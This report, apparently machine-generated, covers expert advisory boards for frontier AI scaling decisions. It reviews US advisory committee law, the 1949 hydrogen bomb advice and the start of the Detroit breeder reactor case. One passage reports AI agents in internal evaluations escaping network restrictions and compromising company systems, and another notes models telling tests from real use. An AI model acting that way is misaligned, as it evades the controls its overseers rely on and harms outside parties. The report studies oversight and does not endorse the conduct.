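# Expert advisory boards for decisions to scale up frontier AI: their design, their independence and the historical record

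## What an expert advisory board is, and which AI decisions it would advise on

An expert advisory board is a standing group of specialists that advises a decision-maker, who is free to reject the advice. Governments rely heavily on such boards. US federal agencies reported 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview written for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). More recently, AI companies, governments and the United Nations have set up boards and panels on AI. The hardest question they could face is whether a developer should build a much larger or more capable system. That question became more pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast. Whether experts can answer it frankly, and whether their advice can affect the decision, depends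 on the timing of the advice and on the board's power and independence.

### Frontier AI and the computing power behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs it on data, measures how far its output falls short of a target, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this a vast number of times. Initial training uses a huge body of text and other data, and post-training then refines the model for particular uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model use more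 computing power while it works out an answer, although larger initial training runs still help.

Training compute is the computing power used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic calculations. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule, test or review applies. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and gives its developer extra duties. Such thresholds become outdated quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, assumes that only 5 to 15 companies will fall under those duties, but warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

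Raw compute also leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute includes them by counting gains in efficiency as if they were extra hardware. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, with methods that need only a third as much to reach the same performance, its effective compute has risen about thirtyfold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers effective compute a better guide to capability than training compute alone. In the company safety frameworks she reviewed, a twofold, fourfold or sixfold rise in effective compute triggered new tests.

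### The points at which developers decide

A scaling decision is a decision to train an AI system with much more computing power, to commit the money and hardware for that, or to put a more capable system to work inside the developer. It is rarely a single event. A developer typically passes through several points:

1. It commits money and hardware, by ordering chips and signing contracts for data centres and electricity. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite a press estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead.
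2. It starts a training run.
3. It moves on to later training stages, where post-training can add abilities that the initial run did not show.
4. It begins internal deployment, which means that its own staff or its other AI systems use the model, before or without public release.
5. It gives the system wider permissions, such as internet access or freedom to act outside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment.
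6. It releases the system to the public.

Formal review tends to happen at public release, although release is not itself a scaling decision. Under the European Commission's code, developers carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market. During development they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they may define by training compute, development stage or the number of people with access. They must also describe whether outside input affects the decision to continue development, and by what process, though the wording allows them to answer that it has no effect.

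Advisers consulted before training, unlike those consulted before release, have no system to test, so they must reason from smaller models, past trends, and the developer's security and plans. This evidence is thin. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, new abilities can surprise even the people who build a model, and nobody understands well how compute translates into performance. The advantage of advice at this stage is that the developer can still stop cheaply, at least if it has not already bought the hardware, and there are no weights yet to steal or misuse.

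Much more evidence is available just before release, but by then the developer has paid for the system and may have used it internally for months. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. They also describe a wider "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm data leaves society exposed.

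Some harms occur before a model is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that met only to discuss public releases would have had no reason to examine this internal activity.

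### Advisers, evaluators, auditors and regulators

People discussing AI oversight often confuse four roles. An adviser recommends what to do. An evaluator measures what a system can do, for instance whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor checks an organisation's conduct or records against a standard, usually after the event. A regulator applies the law and can issue orders.

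One body may hold more than one role, and the labels often suggest more power than the body has. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this criticism of Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access inside the company, which Anthropic compared to bank supervision. They reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for pay, can escalate through steps that everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with employee-level access and the right to publish has neither that independence nor those powers.

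An adviser's main contribution is independent criticism rather than information. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, observed that a senior official usually has plenty of information from staff and contractors. But it passes through several layers of subordinates, each able to remove parts of it, so the official needs an outsider who can criticise the result without fear of losing a job. They also doubted that advisers could keep to purely technical questions, because the evidence on a new drug or aircraft is never complete and postponing a decision is itself a decision. The same problem arises with a training run, because a test score does not settle whether to build the next model.

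### A ladder of powers

Advisory bodies differ most in what they can oblige a decision-maker to do. The weakest power is to be heard before the decision. Next come the power to see confidential evidence and then the power to publish advice without permission. A stronger power is to impose a duty to respond, which requires the decision-maker to answer with reasons but not necessarily to comply. Above that is the power to delay, for a fixed period or until the developer meets a condition. The strongest is the power to refuse. Delay and refusal are forms of stop authority, and a board that holds either is no longer merely advisory. The order is not strict, since a group of outsiders can publish freely without seeing any confidential evidence.

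An American dispute over pesticides shows that a panel with only the lower powers could help to change policy, given a receptive president, but could not delay a single spraying. In 1963 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists advising the White House, learned that the Department of Agriculture planned to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. The panel objected vigorously, but the department sprayed on schedule. The panel's report went to President Kennedy, who published it and asked agencies to carry out its recommendations. Primack and von Hippel credit that report and a later one with starting to turn federal policy away from mass eradication of insects, though campaigners needed about another decade to curb commercial misuse of pesticides.

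An overseer may also leave its strongest powers unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and that the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore treat a stop authority that nobody has exercised or tested as a claim rather than a fact. They also consider the number of stops a poor measure, because frequent stops may reflect either vigilance or bad work earlier on, and prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

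### The parts of independence

A claim that a board is independent can be checked by breaking it into parts: who appoints the members, who pays them, how long they serve and who can remove them, what information they can obtain, who controls the agenda, whether they have their own staff, whether they may publish and dissent, and what outside interests they hold. A board can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. NASA, the US space agency, requires the teams that check software on which astronauts' lives depend to have separate technical staff, managers and budget.

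Who appoints the advisers matters because officials tend to choose people who share their outlook. Primack and von Hippel cite a study by Anne Cahn of the scientists who advised on an American missile-defence system. With very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers who supported deployment also advised the Pentagon, and the only Pentagon advisers who opposed it also advised the president. An adviser's post therefore predicted the advice, though Cahn's finding does not show whether the two institutions picked like-minded people or changed their advisers' minds.

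Rules on dissent can do as much damage as a bad appointment. Before the 1963 pesticide report, a National Academy of Sciences committee studied pesticides and wildlife under a rule that every member had to approve everything in its reports. Several members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture and to manufacturers. These ties were conflicts of interest, meaning financial or personal stakes that could bias an adviser's judgement, and the unanimity rule in effect gave each conflicted member a veto. The committee gave two pages to wildlife losses from pest control in agriculture.

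An advisory board's access to evidence and its independence can conflict. The organisation under review controls the evidence and the meeting rooms, so it can attach conditions to both or withdraw them. The people best able to interpret evidence about frontier AI are also likely to have worked for a developer, or to hope to. The US Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee has worked both inside and outside the agency. The bureau used to appoint the committee's members, and its leaders attended the meetings and received the recommendations. The government abolished the committee in early 2025. In September, the members began to meet again on their own, without agency staff, as The Independent reported in *Experts independently resurrect Census Bureau advisory committee axed by Trump administration* (2025). Nobody could dismiss them any longer, but their chair, Barbara Entwisle, did not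 know whether the bureau would listen.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The fullest set of written rules for advisory boards is the US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. Congress passed it partly because special interests seemed to have too much influence over federal officials, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get collective advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The committees can only advise, and officials make the final decision.

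The Act requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, a law creating a committee must also ensure that the committee's advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The procedures in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) include public meetings, advance notice, detailed minutes and open records. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, rewrote the detailed regulations in December 2025 through *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025). The minimum notice for a meeting is now 7 days, down from 15. The table compares the parts of independence with the current rules, drawing on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025)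 and on Stuessy and Marchsteiner.

| Part of independence | Rule for US federal advisory committees |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The agency head chooses, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise |
| Pay | Optional in most cases, with a ceiling at a senior federal salary |
| Tenure and removal | Members normally serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them; most committees lapse after two years without renewal |
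| Access | Agencies should plan for access to key decision-makers |
| Agenda | A federal officer must call or approve each meeting, may adjourn it, and approves the agenda except for presidential committees |
| Staff | The agency normally supplies support |
| Publication | Meetings and records are open by default; the agency head can close a meeting by giving written reasons |
| Outside interests | Members who serve as temporary government employees disclose their finances; members who represent an interest group face no conflict review |

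The Act tries to protect advice from the appointing authority, but the regulations leave that authority with removal power, the power to dismiss a member or close the board. Presidents of both parties have used it to close many committees at once. Orders in 1993 and 2019 each required agencies to end at least a third of the committees they could legally close. The latest closures affected science more. KMUW's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports a count of more than 100 science-focused committees closed under the second Trump administration, including one on long COVID that had never met. The White House called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". An executive order cannot abolish a committee that Congress requires by statute, and 58 per cent of the committees in 2023 were of that kind.

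Advisory committees are less open in practice than the default suggests. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015) that 71.1 per cent of meetings were closed in fiscal 2014. Panels that review grant applications close their meetings to protect trade secrets and personal information, so the figure alone does not show that agencies were hiding policy advice. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the committees it reviewed met most transparency requirements, but that some had not settled their advice in open session or had not compiled minutes. Most committees also have no right to a response. The government must tell Congress what became of the recommendations only when a presidential committee has reported publicly, and it must do so within a year.

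The Act does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, or to those of the Director of National Intelligence when the director finds that security rules out compliance. National Academy of Sciences committees follow separate provisions. The Act also allows an official to gather experts and hear their individual views without following its procedures, as long as the group does not form a collective recommendation. It does not cover bodies with mainly operational functions, such as making government decisions, or committees that private organisations create and the executive branch does not control. An AI company's own advisory board therefore does not have to follow the Act's procedures unless the company adopts them.

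### Questions for every case

Even advice that a decision-maker follows may have had no influence. Primack and von Hippel describe officials who used expert committees to delay a decision, to shield a policy from attack or to justify a reversal they already wanted. The historical committees and the AI boards therefore call for the same questions:

- Which decision did the advisers address, and how much money or equipment had the organisation already committed?
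- Who appointed and paid them, and who could dismiss them or close the board?
- What could they see, who controlled their agenda and staff, and what outside interests did they have?
- Who received the advice, did it become public, and did anyone owe a reply?
- Could the advisers delay or refuse anything, and did they ever do so?
- What did the decision-maker do, and is there evidence that the advice changed it?
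- What happened to the advisers afterwards?

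## The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

In October 1949 the US government's senior scientific advisers on nuclear weapons opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The advisers had great personal prestige, access to secret evidence and stronger legal protection than most federal advisory boards have today. Their defeat is therefore a strong test of how far even well-placed advisers can influence the pursuit of a capability goal, a target defined by what a technology will be able to do. The goal in this case was a bomb up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

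### The committee and its legal position

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put US nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of nine. The president appointed the committee's members for six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years. Members chose their own chair, met at least four times a year and received $50 for each day of meetings, plus expenses. The Act had no clause on dismissing them, but the president did not have to reappoint them.

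The Act limited their advice to "scientific and technical matters" and gave them no route past the Commission. A parallel committee of military officers could take a disagreement to the secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take it to the president. The Act also did not specify how the scientists should get information or choose subjects, as the members noted in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952).

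J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, was its most prestigious member. The others were the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe of the United Fruit Company, Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories, and Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech and later President Nixon's science adviser.

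All of them had led major wartime projects, so the committee was expert and close-knit but narrow. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history based largely on letters, diaries and government files, adds that the two members from industry often deferred to the rest. Several members also sat on other high-level committees. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), this gave them more influence than their seats alone would have. Herbert York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that the bomb's advocates later secured.

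### The question after the first Soviet test

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, which the scientists called the Super, would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, after an atomic bomb had heated them to hundreds of millions of degrees. Deuterium is cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the size of the explosion had no natural limit. Igniting it seemed to require tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Reactors making tritium would make less plutonium, so for each Super it built, the country would have several fewer atomic bombs.

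The committee had supported slow research on the Super since 1947. Edward Teller, the physicist who advocated it most persistently, later estimated that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a total of eleven months. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The news shocked Washington, even though most atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it had taken about four.

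The case for the Super reached Truman before the General Advisory Committee had met to discuss it. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. He took his memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's joint committee on atomic energy, and had it passed to the president. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists from Berkeley, lobbied McMahon and the commissioners in person.

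The Commission's questions to the committee went well beyond technical matters. The Commission asked how much talent, money and building capacity the Super would require, but also whether the United States would use such a weapon, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. Eight members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should not make that effort. The members heard from diplomats, intelligence staff, physicists and military leaders. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's main value would be "psychological".

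The eight members at the meeting began with different views. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had told Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and on the Saturday Fermi still wanted to explore it. Conant flatly opposed the weapon on moral grounds. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, believed that without Conant the report might have favoured the bomb.

### The report of 30 October 1949

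The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by asking for more nuclear weapons work. It wanted the Commission to study new plants for producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in atomic bombs, and not to reject any merely because they were expensive. It urged a stronger effort on tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Provided that tests planned for 1951 went well, it also strongly favoured boosted bombs, which are atomic bombs that burn more efficiently because they contain a little fusion fuel. York emphasises that these recommendations did not come from people who opposed nuclear weapons in general.

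No member would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super. The report gave technical reasons first. Theory could not settle whether a design would work. Only an actual test would add much confidence, and many tests might be needed. The committee could not say whether the weapon would be cheaper than atomic bombs for each square mile destroyed. Yet it judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

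That estimate weakened the committee's case, since an official could easily read it as a reason to start. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of understating the technical prospects to serve his moral views. York replies that, given what anyone knew in 1949, the forecast could hardly have been more positive.

The members also agreed on a moral and political position. They hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort. They asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy, but they disagreed about what kind of commitment the United States should make.

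### Two forms of refusal

Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley signed it with him. They wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no limit, and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they reasoned, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They did not think an American Super would deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, but they thought refusing to build one might set an example that limited the "totality of war".

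Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a different policy, in which the president would tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop these weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a rival could not reach an advanced stage without a test, and existing instruments would very probably detect one. American planes had just used such instruments to detect the Soviet atomic test.

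Galison and Bernstein see this annex as a middle way between the majority and the bomb's advocates, while York reads it as even stronger opposition, with a worldwide pledge loosely attached. The text supports both readings, since its moral language is harsher than the majority's and its policy more flexible. A president could have defended the annex more easily in public, because any refusal would have come from Moscow. But Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union declined.

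Galison and Bernstein also point out that neither annex answered the other, and that no member explained why a committee that had backed slow work on the Super for more than two years now wanted no work on it at all. They attribute these gaps partly to the rushed weekend.

DuBridge supplied one missing argument in December, five weeks after the report. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives only a hundredfold increase in area. Against any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs and reactor time that could make four more, so it would take the place of eight. Allowing for further costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two to three times cheaper for the area destroyed. This was a serious argument about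 value for money, but the lobbying was already well under way.

### How the advice lost

The committee reported to the Commission, not to the president, so its advice reached Truman as one opinion among several. On 9 November the commissioners split 3–2 against the Super, with Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike opposed and Strauss and Gordon Dean in favor. Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had gone home straight after their meeting.

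Supporters of the hydrogen bomb kept pressing their case. McMahon wrote to Truman on 21 November and Strauss did so on 25 November. Between those dates, the Joint Chiefs formally stated that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Rabi later complained that the scientists who lobbied for the bomb had broken the rules. Galison and Bernstein defend them, arguing that Oppenheimer lobbied too and that his opponents had no official channel of their own.

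Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Lilienthal opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and Johnson favoured it, which left Acheson with the deciding voice. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but was not persuaded, and asked an associate how anyone could get "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. After speaking with Acheson, Oppenheimer dropped a plan to appeal directly to the president.

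The three officials met on 22 December and did not meet again for more than a month. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs sent a longer paper, which Truman said made a lot of sense, and at least one member of McMahon's committee threatened to raise the matter on the floor of Congress. By late January Smyth and Pike were wavering. On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein think the outcome was virtually inevitable by then, given the president's own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his worries about Congress and public opinion.

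Lilienthal told the committee about Truman's decision that afternoon. He compared the meeting to a funeral party. Nobody had been obliged to give the committee a reasoned reply. On 10 March Truman secretly endorsed preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. One reason was that he had learned, the day after his January decision, that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

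### The case for going ahead

The argument from Soviet capability did not require proof that the Soviet Union was building a Super. John Manley, the committee's secretary and associate director of Los Alamos, had told the laboratory in October that Americans knew almost nothing about the Soviet effort and should stop assuming any timetable for it. Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon and whether it might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss also asked whether the United States could then risk not having it. Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked in return whether the country could risk the international situation it was helping to create.

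On this view, pursuing the bomb needlessly was a much smaller mistake than going without it. A needless programme would waste the $100–200 million that the Joint Chiefs thought it would cost to find out whether the bomb could work, while lacking the weapon might mean losing a war. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, added that it was foolish to abstain without inspections. The weapon was also militarily attractive because a single aircraft that got through could destroy a city even with poor aim. The committee reasonably answered that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. But that depended on Soviet leaders and American allies seeing the balance in the same way, and physicists had no special knowledge of how they would see it.

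McMahon attacked the moral distinction between atomic bombs and the Super. He asked what difference there was between 1,000 square miles scorched by one Super and the same area destroyed by 143 atomic bombs, and pointed out that conventional raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had killed more people than the bomb on Hiroshima. DuBridge did not really dispute this, but replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to improve it. That was a fair reply, but in making it he gave up the majority's claim that the Super belonged in "a totally different category".

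The argument most relevant to advisory boards was about who should decide. In March 1950 Teller wrote that scientists should find out how nature works, and that the people and their elected representatives should decide whether to build or use a hydrogen bomb. This supports Truman's right to reject the committee's advice, but does not show that the committee should have withheld it. The committee was unelected and its legal remit was technical. Its views on Soviet behaviour, world opinion and the killing of civilians were those of well-informed citizens, and Truman was entitled to prefer other people's. But the Commission had asked its members whether the country would use the weapon, and they had recommended telling the public enough to discuss it.

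### The forecasts and the tests

The table compares the committee's predictions with the results of tests over the next six years. The results are from York and from Galison and Bernstein. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Committee's judgement, October 1949 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Better than even chance of a weapon within five years, given a concerted effort | The first American device, Mike, exploded in November 1952 but was the size of a house. Bravo, in March 1954, was suitable for an aircraft |
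| Energy 100 to 1,000 times that of existing atomic bombs | Mike yielded 10 megatons, about 1,000 times the first atomic bombs, and Bravo 15 |
| "By no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade (majority annex) | A partly thermonuclear Soviet bomb in August 1953, far smaller than Mike, and a true superbomb of a few megatons in November 1955 |
| No experiment short of an actual test would add much confidence | A smaller fusion experiment in May 1951, George, gave Teller the confidence to proceed |
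| The weapon would harm America's standing (majority annex) | Bravo's fallout sickened Japanese fishermen, killing one, and set off international protests |

The technical forecasts were mostly good, but the reassurance about the Soviet Union was too optimistic. The forecast for the American bomb came true by a route that nobody had foreseen. In 1950 calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that fusion in the original design would die out. Around the end of that year a panel under Oppenheimer judged a hydrogen bomb unlikely within five years. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel, and Mike exploded less than two years after the panel's forecast. The panel's pessimism was justified for the original design, but the new idea made its forecast wrong. The moral objection did not depend on feasibility,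 so it still applied after the breakthrough, although few people in government still held it.

The committee could not stop the hydrogen bomb, but it may have slowed its development. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained in March 1950 that the coolness of Oppenheimer and other leading physicists towards the project made it hard to recruit theorists. Teller later testified that Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945 could have produced the weapon about four years earlier. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had at first opposed the bomb, replied that the successful design was a matter of inspiration and that the 1950 calculations would have led almost anyone to give up. The failure of the original design supports Bethe's view, since more staff might only have exposed that failure sooner. But nobody can know when a larger team would have found the successful design.

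### York's counterfactual

York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have continued developing atomic and boosted bombs. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still gets the superbomb in November 1955. Its partly thermonuclear test in 1953 has already prompted an American crash programme, which has faster computers and more research to draw on than the real programme had in 1950. The American programme succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956, at nearly the same time as the Soviet one. Meanwhile, the United States has a large atomic arsenal and a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which it actually tested in November 1952.

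York thought a second case more likely. Without the Mike test to show that a better design existed, Soviet scientists would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop one, and the United States would have kept its lead. The best outcome would have been a delay long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to negotiate a ban. York gave this much less than an even chance but considered it worth a small risk. He concluded that following the committee's advice would almost surely not have led to disaster.

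York's argument is strongest on the worst case, because it does not rely on Soviet goodwill. The claim of a long Soviet delay is weaker. York suggested that fallout from Mike may have helped Soviet designers, but historians disagree about this, and Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to extract much information from it. He also found that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, so the majority's example would have had to influence a programme that was already starting. York wrote a quarter of a century later, with knowledge of Soviet progress that Truman did not have.

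### Advisers who changed their minds

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the scientists in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb changed sides, often more than once. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super, as the proposed bomb was called, during the war. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, they sat with Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton on a panel that opposed it. Compton said the panel would prefer defeat in war to victory by such a weapon.

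Of the main figures, only Teller never changed his view of the Super. By 1947, with negotiations on international control of atomic energy deadlocked, Fermi was again urging work on it, and Oppenheimer reluctantly agreed. Both turned against it in October 1949, while Lawrence became one of its leading advocates. After the Korean War began in June 1950 and the new design appeared in 1951, most opponents fell silent or joined in. Fermi, Rabi and Bethe did some work on the project, and Oppenheimer called the design "technically sweet".

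These shifts followed political events at least as closely as they followed the physics. Changing one's mind after Hiroshima or the outbreak of a war is not a fault, but it means that the committee's 1949 verdict rested on more than the technical evidence. The same experts would have given different advice a year earlier or two years later. Officials who knew this history had some reason to treat the report as a political judgement by eminent people.

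### The 1952 panel and the removal of the advisers

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb tried once more to stop it in 1952, through the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Acheson set up the panel that April, with Oppenheimer as chairman and four other members, including the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Acheson had wanted ideas on long-term arms control. He did not expect the panel to urge him to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, planned for that autumn, and seek a ban on all such tests. The panel argued that a test would be a point of no return, and that each side could check a ban from outside the other's territory. Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, objected that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it.

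Acheson and the new defense secretary, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the proposal in October, and Truman never saw it. By then the preparations were hard to stop. Truman would have preferred a short delay so that the test would not fall so close to the presidential election, but the Commission's advisers judged even that too wasteful. The Mike test took place on schedule, three days before the vote.

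The 1949 committee had broken up by this time. Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg left when their terms ended in 1950. In the spring of 1952, four chemists who favoured the bomb wrote to Truman against reappointing Oppenheimer, and one of them told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Air Force leaders also distrusted him, partly because he wanted less reliance on long-range nuclear bombing. Truman replaced Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge when their terms ended that summer. Fixed terms had protected the three only until then, nearly two and a half years after the decision.

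Oppenheimer remained a government consultant with access to secrets. In July 1953 Strauss became chairman of the Commission and soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, citing his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the evidence. A security board held hearings in April and May 1954. Galison and Bernstein treat the bomb as central to the case, noting that all eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported it in 1949. Teller did not call him disloyal, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better.

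At the end of June the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, with only Smyth dissenting. The US energy secretary vacated that decision in 2022. The majority had based it on his character and associations rather than on his advice in 1949, but the loyalty inquiry had still examined his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, under a Commission chairman whom he had opposed on that weapon. The Act protected an adviser's seat on the committee but not the clearance he needed to be useful.

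### Secrecy, and moral advice from technical advisers

Secrecy kept the committee's case from many people who might have weighed it. George Kennan, who advised Acheson on the question as head of policy planning before Nitze, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Without that number he could not judge the committee's central military claim, that the existing arsenal was enough. After a senator mentioned the Super on television in November 1949, Truman barred officials and advisers from discussing it publicly, so the press debated the bomb without them. The committee's report stayed secret until 1974.

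Committee members believed that they might have won an open debate. Polls partly support this. Around the time of Truman's announcement, 73 per cent of Americans backed his decision and 18 per cent did not, but the public was almost evenly split on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before proceeding, although most expected the attempt to fail. An open debate might therefore have built support for the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, but probably not for the majority's unconditional refusal. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists' arguments on either side were decisive, since Truman and Acheson had their own reasons for wanting the bomb.

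Combining technical and moral advice caused harm more slowly. The committee kept the two fairly separate in its report. It estimated the odds of success in one part and argued for refusal in another, and the technical estimate shows no sign of bias. But this did not protect its members' reputation for impartiality. When they doubted the Super's prospects in 1950 and 1951, Strauss complained that people who had first objected on moral grounds were now seizing on scientific ones. He compared relying on them to putting a commander who did not want to fight in charge of a campaign. Their doubts about the original design were correct, but by then the bomb's supporters no longer trusted their technical opinions.

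## The reactor safety committee and the Fermi breeder reactor, 1956–1966

In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety committee warned that nobody could yet show that a new kind of nuclear power plant near Detroit would be safe to run. The Commission allowed construction to begin two months later. Unlike the 1949 hydrogen bomb report, the committee's advice leaked while the dispute was still going on. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required it to review certain projects and report publicly.

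### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Commission both to build up a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) traces much of the Detroit dispute to this double role. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949, wanted private companies rather than the government to build the new power reactors.

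The Commission relied on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, to judge safety. The Commission's own staff for assessing reactor hazards was still new. The committee's members came from universities and industry, and included Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, and Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No statute established the committee, so the Commission controlled its status and organisation, and treated its reports as internal papers. By 1957 its chairman, Rogers McCullough, was also a deputy to Harold Price, whose division recommended whether to grant permits. The committee's position was weaker than that of the General Advisory Committee, whose members had fixed terms under the 1946 Act.

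### How a fast breeder works

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons from about 10,000 miles per second to about one. A fast reactor does not slow them. A breeder also uses its spare neutrons to turn uranium-238, which does not serve as fuel, into plutonium fuel. It can make at least as much fuel as it consumes.

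The Detroit design used liquid sodium to carry heat away. Sodium does this very well without high pressure, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Another worry was stability. In a stable reactor, a rise in temperature weakens the chain reaction, which limits further heating. Tests on EBR-I, a small government breeder in Idaho, showed that under some conditions a rise in temperature strengthened the reaction instead.

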